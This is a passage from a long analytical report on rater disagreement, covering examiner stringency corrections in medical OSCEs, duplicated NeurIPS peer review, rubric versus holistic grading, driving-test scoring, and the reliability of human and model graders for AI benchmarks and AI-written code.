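Two later studies used shared videos to compare examiners in different places. In *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)* (2023), Yeates, Maluf and colleagues compared two hospital sites of the same medical school. The sites differed by only 0.36 points on the 27-point scale, though groups of examiners differed by up to 1.85. Adjusting scores for examiner differences changed whether one student in 126 passed, but it moved 26.9% of students up or down the class ranking by at least a tenth of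 its length. Only two students had failed on the original scores, so hardly anyone was close enough to the pass mark for a small adjustment to change their result. Examiners submitted fewer than half of the requested video scores, which makes the adjustments less certain.

Differences between schools were much larger. In *Inter-school variations in the standard of examiners’ graduation-level OSCE judgements*, Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2024) ran the same six-station examination at four British medical schools with 87 students. Examiners at the most lenient school scored the shared videos an average of 3.44 points higher than examiners at the strictest school, a difference of 16.3% of the scale's range.

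Adjusting for this raised the overall number of failures only from 13 to 14, but it changed the results of 17 students. At the school with the strictest examiners, the failure rate fell from 39.1% to 8.7%, and at the school with the most lenient it rose from zero to 21.7%. A stable overall pass rate is therefore poor evidence that examiners at different places apply the same standard. These percentages come from about two dozen volunteers per school in a practice examination, so they may not hold for examinations that count.

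### When a correction makes scores worse

None of these studies could check whether the adjusted scores were closer to the truth, because nobody knows a real student's true score. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, therefore simulated students whose true scores they had set. They added strictness and random error, in amounts based on the Keele data, and applied the correction 1,000 times under each set of conditions. They assumed that the stricter school also had the more able students, so the original scores hid the difference between schools. The table shows their results for 12 stations, four videos per examiner and 80% of examiners taking part.

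| True gap in strictness between schools (share of the scale) | Error left after correction | Students whose scores became more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 102% | 49% |
| 5% | 83% | 59% |
| 10% | 56% | 75% |
| 20% | 29% | 92% |

When the schools did not really differ in strictness, the correction did not help, and with 18 stations it increased the error by 42%. The model has to estimate strictness from a small number of video scores, which contain random error, so the correction adds some error itself. It removes more error than it adds if the schools really differ.

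A student's adjustment also depended substantially on which videos the researchers selected. Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, recalculated the adjustments from the Keele data with fewer videos. When they used two of the four videos for one set of adjustments and the other two for another, the two sets had a median correlation of only 0.58.

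These findings make the figures from Keele less convincing. Keele's eight groups came from one school, so the simulation without a gap between schools may be the closest match. The correction did not improve accuracy in that simulation. The real groups may have differed more than the simulated ones, but we can't assume that all 18 students whose results changed at the worst pass mark had received the wrong result.

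Yeates and McCray recommend using adjusted scores only where the gap between sites is around 10% to 20% of the scale. For gaps of 5% to 10%, they would keep the original scores and try to improve how examiners score, although *Determining the influence of video based benchmarking* found that one benchmarking exercise had no significant effect on overall variability.

### What a correction takes for granted

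A correction that combines several sittings assumes that each examiner's strictness stays the same over time. McManus and colleagues tested this by estimating strictness separately for earlier and later sittings. The two estimates correlated at 0.60 for examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, but at only 0.13 for those who had seen fewer than 40. Measurement error explains much of why these correlations fall below 1, so experienced examiners seem to remain about equally strict for a year or two. There is too little data to tell whether new examiners do.

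McManus and colleagues therefore advise against telling strict examiners that they are strict, although schools often want to do this so that those examiners will mark more gently. A statistical correction works best if examiners don't change, and the marks of an examiner who is trying to compensate are harder to correct. Shared videos reduce this problem because examiners score them within weeks of the examination, but the correction still depends on examiners being as strict with a video as with a student in the room. At Keele, examiners who scored the same performances in person and on video showed no systematic difference.

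The model also assumes that each examiner is equally strict with every candidate, so it can't correct rater-by-case disagreement.

A harder problem is that a correction moves everyone towards the average examiner, who isn't necessarily right. If strict examiners notice dangerous omissions that others miss, adjusting their marks upwards makes the scores more consistent but less valid. Yeates and colleagues make a similar point about the four schools, noting that a leading school may deliberately demand more than the minimum. They answer that British regulation requires all new doctors to meet a common threshold. That is a good reason to want one standard, but the video scores can't show whether it should match the strictest school, the most lenient one or something in between.

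### Pairing strict examiners with lenient ones

McManus and colleagues suggest pairing each strict examiner with a lenient one instead of adjusting the marks. In the worked example above, the strict and lenient examiners would together give the candidate 5.79 marks on average, compared with 5.81 from two average examiners. Candidates would receive the marks their examiners gave, which are easier to explain and defend than statistically adjusted marks.

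Pairing still requires an estimate of each examiner's stringency, so it also depends on linkage and stable behaviour. But errors in these estimates do less harm in pairing than in score correction. If the estimates are pure noise, the examiners are simply paired at random, whereas using them to correct scores would make the scores worse.

The nearest thing to a test comes from the oral examination for the European Diploma of Anaesthesiology and Intensive Care. In *Influence of pairing in examiner leniency and stringency (‘hawk-dove effect’)*, Sciberras, Klimek and colleagues (2024) analysed three years of the examination, with 2,905 candidates and 325 examiners. Each candidate has four interviews, each with two examiners who mark independently. The examiners formed 1,424 different pairs, whose average leniency was close to zero. Sciberras and colleagues conclude that pairing effectively neutralises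 strict and lenient tendencies.

The data don't support that conclusion. The model sets the average examiner's leniency at zero, so the average over many pairs will be close to zero even if individual pairs are very unbalanced. Many pairs were unbalanced, with both examiners on the strict side in 35.6% and both on the lenient side in 19.4%. Only 44.9% were mixed. This is roughly what chance would produce, because the organisers mostly paired examiners at random, except that they put new examiners with experienced ones. Random pairing helps a little, since the average leniency of two independent examiners varies about 30% less than the leniency of one. Whether deliberate pairing would do better in practice is untested.

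The study supports the PACES estimate of how much strictness matters. Sciberras and colleagues attributed around 26% of the variance to examiners, but they appear to have compared standard deviations, which were 0.42 for examiners and 1.13 for candidates. Squaring these gives examiners about 12% of the combined variance, as in PACES.

### Two clinicians, two interviews

In psychiatric diagnosis, two clinicians often interview the patient separately, so they don't see the same performance. They did so in the field trials for DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, as *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) describes. A different verdict could therefore come from the clinician or the patient, as in the British driving retest. Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues (2010), in *Moving Toward DSM-5*, point out that studies in which clinicians observe a single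 interview miss both differences between interviewers and changes in what the patient says from day to day. The trials produced kappas of 0.56 for bipolar I disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety, as Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) report in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*. Kupfer told Psychiatric News (2012) that most diagnoses had "good to very good reliability", but Boberg and colleagues note that the trials called a kappa of 0.40 good, while researchers in the 1970s had wanted more than 0.7. Boberg and colleagues also removed the patient's variability by giving 1,038 doctors identical written cases. Two doctors still chose the same diagnosis only about 55% of the time, or 0.48 on a chance-corrected scale like that of kappa, so changes in patients' answers can't fully explain diagnostic disagreement.

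## Peer review: reviewers who value different things

Correcting for strictness doesn't help when two raters rank the same work in a different order. Peer review offers good evidence on this kind of disagreement because NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, re-analysed the first experiment, which they had run as programme chairs. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

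### The same papers before two committees

In both years the chairs picked about 10% of submissions at random and assigned each to two independent groups of reviewers. An area chair led each group and recommended a decision.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
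| Authors withdrew after seeing reviews | – | 118 |
| **Split decisions, as a share of all papers** | 43/166 = 25.9% | 203/882 = 23.0% |
| Acceptances, both committees added together | 87 | 401 |
| **Acceptances that the other committee did not share** | 43/87 = 49.4% | 203/401 = 50.6% |

The two percentages in bold differ so much because they divide the same split decisions by different totals. Only the first total includes the papers that both committees rejected. If D is the share of split decisions and a is the average acceptance rate, the second percentage is D/(2a). For 2021 that is 0.230 / (2 × 0.227), or 51%.

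The gap widens as a conference becomes more selective. In 2021 the two committees chose 29 and 25 of the 882 duplicated papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. They disagreed on 48 papers, which was 5% of the total but 89% of their 54 choices.

If two committees accepted papers at random at the 2021 rate, they would disagree on 35.1% of them. The actual committees disagreed on 23.0%, which gives a kappa of 0.34. The 2014 figures give 0.33. The 2021 rate may slightly understate disagreement because it counts the 118 withdrawn papers as agreements, although no committee finished judging them. Without those papers, the disagreement rate is 26.6%.

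Many of the splits were close calls. Area chairs could mark a recommendation as one that might move up or down, and if we count these close calls as agreement, the 2021 split rate falls to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had split. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline, in 45% stood by the original decision, and in 7% sided with the other committee. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts, each unanimously.

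More recent figures are similar. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to simulate a second committee for each year from 2017 to 2025. The two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend while submissions grew about 24-fold. The simulation may slightly underestimate disagreement, since it produced too little when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment with four reviewers per paper.

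### What remains after strictness

Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of the 2014 scores into three parts: 1.28 from differences between papers, 0.24 from differences in how strict reviewers are, and 1.27 from everything else. Strictness accounts for only 9% of the total. When it is removed, about half of the remaining variance is specific to one reviewer's view of one paper.

They describe this half as subjective opinion, but it is a residual, so it also includes lapses of attention and changes of mind. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, reviewers who scored the same material again two weeks later were only moderately consistent with their first scores.

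The estimate of one half may also be too low. If two single reviewers correlate at 0.50, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.75 between the averages of two groups of three. The NeurIPS committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare this with the figure for single reviewers, not the one for averages, and treat it as a match for their model. The correlation may be lower than predicted because reviewers on the same committee influence each other, so the model counts their shared opinion as the paper's quality. Huang describes this problem in the ICLR scores.

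### How reviewers can agree on every criterion and still split

Cortes and Lawrence suggest that some of the disagreement comes from reviewers weighting the criteria differently. The 2014 instructions described quality, clarity, originality and significance separately, but reviewers had to give one overall score, so each decided how much each criterion should count.

Suppose two reviewers mark three papers out of ten for novelty, soundness and clarity, and agree on every mark. Each accepts a paper if its overall score is at least 6. Reviewer A weights novelty at 60% and soundness at 20%. Reviewer B does the reverse, and both weight clarity at 20%.

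| | Novelty | Soundness | Clarity | A's overall score | B's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6.8 (accept) | 5.2 (reject) |
| Paper 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.2 (reject) | 6.8 (accept) |
| Paper 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 (reject) | 3.0 (reject) |

For paper 1, A's score is 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8. Both reviewers average 5.0 over the three papers, so neither is stricter, and correcting for strictness wouldn't change their scores. The gap between their scores is 0.4 × (novelty − soundness). They therefore disagree about papers that are strong in novelty and weak in soundness, or the reverse, and agree about a paper that is equally weak in every respect. A rubric that fixed the weights would remove these disagreements, though someone would still have to choose the weights.

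The evidence that real reviewers value different things is mostly indirect. Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers evaluate 25 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that individual reviewers were consistent, but differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score. Reviewers who each weight the criteria in their own way would produce this pattern, but so would reviewers who differ only in strictness, with some taking off more points for every weakness.

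Another problem is that all 25 applications eventually won funding, and including only strong applications can lower reliability estimates. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee analyzed 72 biomedical applications with three reviewers each. They estimated a single reviewer's reliability at 0.37 to 0.43 over the full set, but the estimates were low, and sometimes exactly zero, when they kept only the top-scoring applications. Pier's result therefore doesn't show that reviewers can't tell a good proposal from a bad one.

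The choice of index matters here too. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement on European research grants, and suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were of high quality. When all the marks are high, they can be close together even if reliability is low.

Low reliability is also common in journals, which receive good and bad work alike. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34 and the average kappa was 0.17. Larger studies found less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies tend to get published only if their results look good. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.34, the average of three reviewers' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.61.

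### Arbitrary decisions or useful variety

Many researchers take figures like these as evidence that decisions are arbitrary. A paper's fate, and perhaps its author's career, depends on who happens to review it. Others welcome some disagreement. Bornmann and colleagues quote Bailar, who considers too much agreement a sign that some reviewers are redundant, and Langfeldt, who argues that a panel with low agreement may be highly competent because it represents many views of what good research is.

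Reviewers of the same paper notice different things. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split the public reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 experiment into separate claims. One reviewer raised about 20% of the issues raised by all of a paper's reviewers, and a committee of three or four raised 57%. Only 34% of reviewers' claims had a counterpart in the other committee's reviews.

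This supports the argument for variety, but more varied criticisms help only if they are correct and affect the decision. The model checked the concrete claims about 101 of the papers and found that the papers contradicted 18% of them. Some of those criticisms may have been fair when they were made, because the check used final versions that authors could have corrected. Claims that both committees made were no more likely to be right than claims that only one made.

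Area chairs nevertheless left most criticisms out of their decision notes and favoured those that several reviewers shared. The notes included 6% of the issues that only one reviewer had raised and 57% of those that three or more had raised. Whether an issue was correct made no difference to whether it was included.

It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from identifiable differences between reviewers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Most of the associations it found between disagreement and factors such as reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise were small.

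### Is agreement better on weak work?

Defenders of peer review also argue that reviewers agree about weak work even if they disagree about the best work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer grant applications, but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. The NeurIPS figures look similar. In 2021, one committee agreed with 49% of the other's decisions to accept a paper and 85% of its decisions not to accept one.

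But most of that difference is due to the acceptance rate. Committees deciding at random would confirm 23% of acceptances and 77% of non-acceptances. In both cases the real committees closed about 34% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. This share must be the same for both, because each paper the committees split on counts as both an unconfirmed acceptance and an unconfirmed rejection. Accept-or-reject decisions from two interchangeable committees therefore can't show that committees agree more on weak papers.

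If reviewers weight criteria differently, their scores could show it, but the evidence is unfavourable. In the grant study, reviewers' scores were further apart for the poorer applications, though these also covered a wider part of the scale. In the simulated grant review, the researchers deliberately weakened some parts of a proposal, and reliability fell. The share of reviewers who gave the most common score was about half as large on the weakened criteria. Private weights should matter most for uneven proposals, but here the reviewers disagreed in their scores on individual criteria, so weights can't be the whole explanation.

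### What later citations can settle

Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the 2014 submissions had received after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average review score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers identified weak papers well but were bad at identifying strong ones.

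Part of this contrast is another effect of a narrow range: accepted papers all have high scores, which weakens the correlation among them. If scores are normally distributed and the top quarter of papers is accepted, the relation that produces a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would produce one of about 0.15 among accepted papers. The remaining difference, between 0.15 and 0.05, is small enough to be chance.

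These results give little support to either view of disagreement. Scores predicted citations among rejected papers, so they weren't purely arbitrary, though a correlation of 0.22 is weak evidence of skill. Among accepted papers, the average score didn't help to identify the influential ones, as it should have if varied reviewers made better decisions together. The analysis also doesn't test whether papers that divided their reviewers later did better, which would be a more direct test of the value of variety.

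Answers to two other questions on the same form did predict citations of accepted papers. The correlation was 0.16 for a yes-or-no judgment of potential impact and 0.25 for the reviewer's confidence. Cortes and Lawrence think confidence may reflect how clearly the paper was written. Reviewers apparently had useful information that their overall scores didn't capture, which is a good reason to record separate judgments.

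Citations are a poor measure of quality. Papers on popular topics are cited more, appearing at NeurIPS may itself increase a paper's citations, and authors may have improved their rejected papers before publishing them elsewhere.

### More consistent reviews with AI

Language models can make reviews more consistent. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of AI reviewers disagreed less than the NeurIPS committees did. But as Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that chose papers by counting references would also agree.

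Liu and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula:

error = variance between reviewers + bias²

A shared aid reduces error only if it lowers variance by more than it raises squared bias. In one test of such an aid, 20 people each ranked two sets of three NeurIPS papers, one set with a checklist of factual questions that a language model had already answered and one without. They put 22% of pairs in the wrong order with the checklist and 48% without it. But correctness was judged against the NeurIPS 2021 order, so the experiment shows that the checklist brought people closer to earlier reviewers, who may have been wrong. NeurIPS 2026 has also tested AI assistants for reviewers, and EMNLP, a language-technology conference, has sent AI-written reviews to authors.

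### When no outcome shows who was right

The NeurIPS committees could also flag papers for ethical concerns, which is much closer to AI safety evaluation. In 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Citation counts can't show which flags were justified.

Judgments of dangerous capabilities are also hard to check against outcomes. Cortes and Lawrence could follow rejected papers because other conferences and journals published them. But if a developer withholds a model because graders think it could help someone build a weapon, nobody finds out what would have happened after release. If the developer releases it, a year without severe harm is weak evidence that the graders who called it safe were right, because such harm may be rare or slow to appear.

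Evaluators therefore have to rely partly on graders' reasons to resolve disagreements that outcomes can't. If only one grader reports a fatal error in a model's instructions, an expert can check the instructions. If both graders see the error but disagree about how much partial help should count, more checking won't settle the matter, and whoever is responsible for the decision has to choose the weights. An average score hides which kind of disagreement occurred. It can also hide a hazard that only one grader noticed, and nothing in the NeurIPS reviews suggests that a point is less likely to be correct because only one reviewer raised it.

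## Matrix rubrics and holistic verdicts

Each NeurIPS reviewer decided privately how much novelty or soundness should count. In a matrix rubric, those weights are set by a rule. The rubric lists criteria and levels, the rater judges each criterion separately, and the rule combines the marks. A holistic verdict is one overall judgment, with no fixed rule for combining its parts.

### Three rules for the same marks

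Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that a toddler has scalded a hand with hot tea. Answer A explains calmly how to cool and cover the burn, but doesn't mention seeing a doctor. Two graders are asked for a holistic verdict. One writes "acceptable" because the first aid is right, and the other writes "unacceptable" because a doctor should look at a small child's scalded hand. Both graders noticed the same things, but their verdicts don't show this.

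The examiners might give identical marks on a rubric, as in the column for answer A below. Answer B sends the parent to a doctor but also recommends ice, which can damage burned skin.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First aid is correct (0–4) | 4 | 2 |
| Says when to get medical help (0–4) | 1 | 4 |
| Steps are clear (0–4) | 4 | 4 |
| Tone suits a frightened parent (0–4) | 4 | 4 |
| Recommends something harmful | no | yes |
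| **Adding points: at least 11 of 16** | pass (13) | pass (14) |
| **Minimum: at least 2 on every criterion** | fail | pass |
| **Critical fault: nothing harmful** | pass | fail |

Adding points lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so answer A's clear steps and kind tone compensate for the missing advice. Requiring a minimum score on every criterion prevents this. The critical-fault rule covers only a short list of unacceptable mistakes, which includes the ice but not the omission. Someone still has to decide how bad each mistake is. Rubric writers decide this once and openly, whereas graders who give holistic verdicts decide it again for every answer.

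Many tests mix the rules, as the British driving test does with its limit on driving faults and its ban on serious ones.

The rule also affects how often graders agree. Suppose an answer meets all five yes-or-no criteria, and two graders each misjudge any given criterion 5% of the time, with independent errors. If passing requires all five, each grader passes the answer with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.77, and they reach the same verdict 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of the time. If passing requires only four, they agree 96% of the time. But an answer that actually fails one criterion then has an 82% chance of passing, compared with 4% under the stricter rule, so higher agreement can mean just that the rule lets more bad answers through.

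### Scoring drivers at set places

In the early 1990s California developed a road test in which examiners scored set manoeuvres at set places, though a disqualifying error counted anywhere. Under the old, less structured test, they watched for errors throughout the drive and subtracted points for each one.

In *The California Driver Performance Evaluation Project*, Hagge (1994) reports a trial in which two examiners in the same car scored each applicant independently. Among new drivers who completed the test, the two examiners' totals correlated at 0.81. Shumaker (1994) found a correlation of 0.69 for the old test at the same six offices.

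The new test was also five to ten minutes longer, and its examiners had just had a week of training and three days of practice. The applicants were different people too, and at least 63 of the 553 selected did not take part because they weren't ready to drive on a freeway.

Length probably explains part of the gain. Shumaker notes that when Ratz lengthened California's old test in 1978, the correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.75. But the new test did about as well with half its manoeuvres, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.76, so the set places or the accompanying training probably helped too. Shumaker's summary of earlier road tests also supports this. A ten-minute Oklahoma test with set observation places reached 0.84, while a version of a Michigan test that examiners scored along the whole route reached 0.74.

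The new form didn't make all examiners equally consistent. The correlation was 0.94 in Westminster and 0.68 in Fullerton. That gap is wider than the one between the two tests, though each figure comes from a single pair of examiners. Correlations also don't measure how strict examiners are. In San Jose, one examiner failed 67% of the applicants and the other failed 56% of the same people.

Pass-or-fail results, including disqualifications, correlated at 0.84, but this figure may be inflated because the front-seat examiner could stop the drive after a disqualifying error, which revealed the verdict to the examiner in the back. The figure is far higher than the kappa of 0.42 in the Norwegian driving study, and the choice of statistic explains little of the gap, because correlation and kappa are nearly equal for verdicts like these.

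Applicants passed the driving test if they made no disqualifying error and at most 20 ordinary ones. Disqualifications made up 73% of all failures, but the share ranged from 33% in San Jose to 90% in Fullerton. Hagge could not tell whether the drivers differed or whether examiners in some offices were more willing to disqualify them.

The number of applicants also drops suspiciously after 20 errors. The front-seat examiners recorded 19 errors for 21 applicants and 20 errors for 18 applicants, but 21 errors for only five applicants. Hagge suggests that they may have adjusted some totals to keep applicants under the limit. If so, these examiners reached an overall verdict first and then filled in the form to match it.

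Structure doesn't always make results more consistent. The Norwegian Institute of Transport Economics' *A New Driving Test* (1984) describes a standardised test that gave more varied results than the ordinary one, apparently because the criteria were imprecise and the examiners poorly trained.

Norway still relies on examiners' discretion. Aasvik and Uhlving (2018) reviewed the Norwegian test by observing drives, interviewing examiners and surveying 77 examiners and 288 driving teachers. They found that the test mostly followed the rules and that examiners were well pleased with their training in overall, discretionary assessment. But examiners who are pleased with their training may still disagree, and the review's summary gives no agreement figure to compare with the 28% of split verdicts that Bjørnskau reported. Candidates who fail do at least get a record of the verdict, in the form of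 a copy of the examiner's form, according to the Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *Practical driving test*.

### Grading work piece by piece

Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, randomly assigned 24 Swedish teachers to two ways of grading. All the teachers graded the same four pupils, who had each written four short texts in English. The analytic group graded each text as it arrived over a semester and then gave a final grade. The holistic group received all the texts at once and gave only a final grade.

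Pairs of teachers gave the same final grade 66% of the time in the analytic group (kappa 0.60) and 46% of the time in the holistic group (kappa 0.41). When Jönsson and Balan also counted grades one step apart as agreement, the figures were 94% and 90%, so most of the difference between the groups came from choices between neighbouring grades.

The analytic group split the work by assignment, not by criterion, so this was not a test of matrix rubrics. The group's members also saw the texts over several months, which may itself have helped. With only four pupils, one unusual set of texts could change the result a lot.

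In their written reasons, both groups of teachers cited much the same criteria and saw the same strengths and weaknesses in each pupil, yet they often gave different grades. This would happen if each teacher gave the criteria their own weights, as the NeurIPS reviewers did.

*Analytic or holistic?* (Jönsson, Balan and Hartell, 2021) reports a larger experiment with 74 teachers of English or mathematics. Analytic grading again produced more agreement, but the difference was statistically significant only in English. The holistic graders referred to the criteria more often when they explained their grades. Analytic graders more often mentioned grade levels without naming any criteria, perhaps because they were partly averaging grades they had already given. Averaging would make final grades more consistent even if teachers looked no more closely at the pupil's work.

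### Checklists and overall ratings in medicine

Medical schools have long debated whether examiners should tick off actions on a checklist or rate the whole performance on a global scale. In pooled results from simulation-based assessments of health professionals, inter-rater reliability was 0.81 for checklists (21 studies) and 0.78 for global scales (23 studies), a difference well within the margin of error.

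The two forms differed more in how consistently they ranked people across tasks. Reliability across tasks was 0.69 for checklists and 0.80 for global scales, though from only ten studies of each. A checklist has to be rewritten for every task, while a global scale can stay the same. Consistency across tasks may matter more than agreement between examiners to someone who wants to know how a doctor will handle the next patient.

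*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) found that overall ratings were clearly more reliable than checklist ratings. Eight raters watched videos of 22 Dutch trainee doctors, each treating a simulated emergency. The reliability of a single rater was 0.50 on a global scale, compared with 0.30 for whether the actions on the checklist were correct and 0.39 for whether they were timely. The raters came from different specialties, and later discussions showed that they disagreed about which items were relevant.

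Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that global scales should generally replace checklists, but their data don't support such a broad recommendation. When examiners first assessed the 22 trainees in person, they marked 93% of the checklist items as correct and timely. Scores that high leave little difference between trainees, which by itself lowers reliability. Each trainee also faced only one scenario, so the study can't show whether scores are consistent across tasks. The global scale wasn't reliable either, since it would take four raters to reach a reliability of 0.80.

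Other evidence suggests that the assessor matters more than the type of rubric. In *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026) had two independent assessors mark each of 274 student essays. Every assessor gave both a holistic and an analytic score, and the two scores did not differ significantly. Experienced assessors agreed more closely with the final grade.

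The title claims more than this design can show. An assessor who has just scored an essay by one method is likely to give it a similar score by the other, so similar scores are weak evidence that the two methods work equally well. If experienced assessors had more say in the final grade, that alone would explain their agreement with it.

Neither experience nor a shared rubric guarantees agreement. In Sollerman's *How Raters Differ*, six experienced teachers used the same rubrics to rate 74 pupils in oral mathematics and seldom gave exactly the same mark. Graders can also be inconsistent with themselves. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) describes 22 graders who didn't notice that they had received the same assignment twice. Only one gave it the same marks both times for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation.

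A rubric can also correct a bias that raters share, which agreement statistics would not show. ASCD's *Can Rubrics Reduce Grading Bias* describes an experiment by Quinn in which teachers assessed a young pupil's story. The pupil's brother was called Dashawn in one version and Connor in the other, to suggest that the pupil was Black or white. On a vague scale, teachers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to rate the Dashawn version as up to standard. With a rubric, the gap nearly disappeared.

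### Criteria and expert verdicts for AI outputs

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues published in 2025, tests AI models' answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. A grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Researchers then usually measure agreement with macro-F1, which is built from an F1 score for each verdict:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the verdict "met", TP counts the criteria that both raters marked as met, and FP and FN count those that only one rater marked as met. F1 for "met" is therefore the same as the positive agreement described earlier. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses macro-F1 because, unlike percent agreement, it gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones.

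Even so, macro-F1 can overstate how well raters agree. The two graders of the 1,000 transcripts confirmed only half of each other's harm flags, but their macro-F1 would be (0.50 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.75.

Physicians disagree fairly often even on yes-or-no criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reports that two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. On a small set of cases from the original HealthBench, agreement between physicians was 0.728 on a version of macro-F1.

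*GDPval* (2025) tests AI models on tasks from real occupations and uses holistic verdicts. Experts rank two or more pieces of work without knowing who or what produced them, and explain their ranking. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and a comparison took more than an hour on average.

These similar figures can't show which form is better, because the tasks, experts and statistics all differ. Comparing two rubrics is more informative. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on professional tasks, human raters also judged yes-or-no criteria, but they agreed 99.8% of the time. The researchers had narrowed the criteria to substantive facts, quantities and structural requirements. Agreement therefore depends heavily on which criteria a rubric includes, and rubric writers can raise it by dropping the questions on which experts disagree, which may be the most important ones for a safety evaluation.

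### Model graders

A model grader is an AI model that scores outputs in place of a human rater. It costs much less than an expert and often agrees with people nearly as much as they agree with one another. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. On HealthBench, a GPT-4.1 grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reported 0.707 on a sample of 3,000 graded answers.

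Matching experts is a low bar when they agree with one another only 71% of the time, but even a small gap can be important when they agree almost perfectly. MKA's grader agreed with humans on 96.2% of criteria, which the paper describes as 96.4% of the human level. But the grader disagreed with a human 19 times as often as humans disagreed with one another (3.8% of criteria versus 0.2%).

The rule for accepting a model grader also needs care. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians judge the same criteria as the grader. It compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician settled the cases where those two disagreed. The study would accept the grader if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average.

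That last condition makes a weak grader easier to accept when the researchers have less evidence about it, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval, which is more likely to include the physicians' average. A safer rule would set a margin in advance and require the whole interval to lie above it.

A grader may also favour answers from its own developer's models. JHealthBench-L's plan guards against this by ranking such models with a second grader as well.

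### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests of code work like a rubric with a minimum on every criterion, since a program has to pass them all. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared the results of such tests with human judgments of whether the code is usable.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Its code passed the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then checked 15 of its solutions for five kinds of problem: faulty core functions, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other quality problems. A solution had to be free of all five to count as ready to use, and none was. Each had at least three of the problems, so none would have passed even if the rule had required only three good marks out of five.

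In METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers, who decide such questions in practice, reviewed 296 changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers did not know who or what had written the changes. They said whether they would accept each one and gave a main reason for any rejection. They accepted roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests, after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their verdicts.

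Failing the tests was more informative than passing them. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68%. But on average they rated these changes as about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the disagreements were about finishing touches. Inconsistency between raters is not the only reason for the rejections, since standards may have shifted since the original decisions and the maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks.

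METR corrects for this by dividing by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. The correction assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good work but never accept bad work. If g is the share of good changes and f is the chance that a maintainer accepts a bad one, then:

share accepted = 0.68g + f(1 − g)

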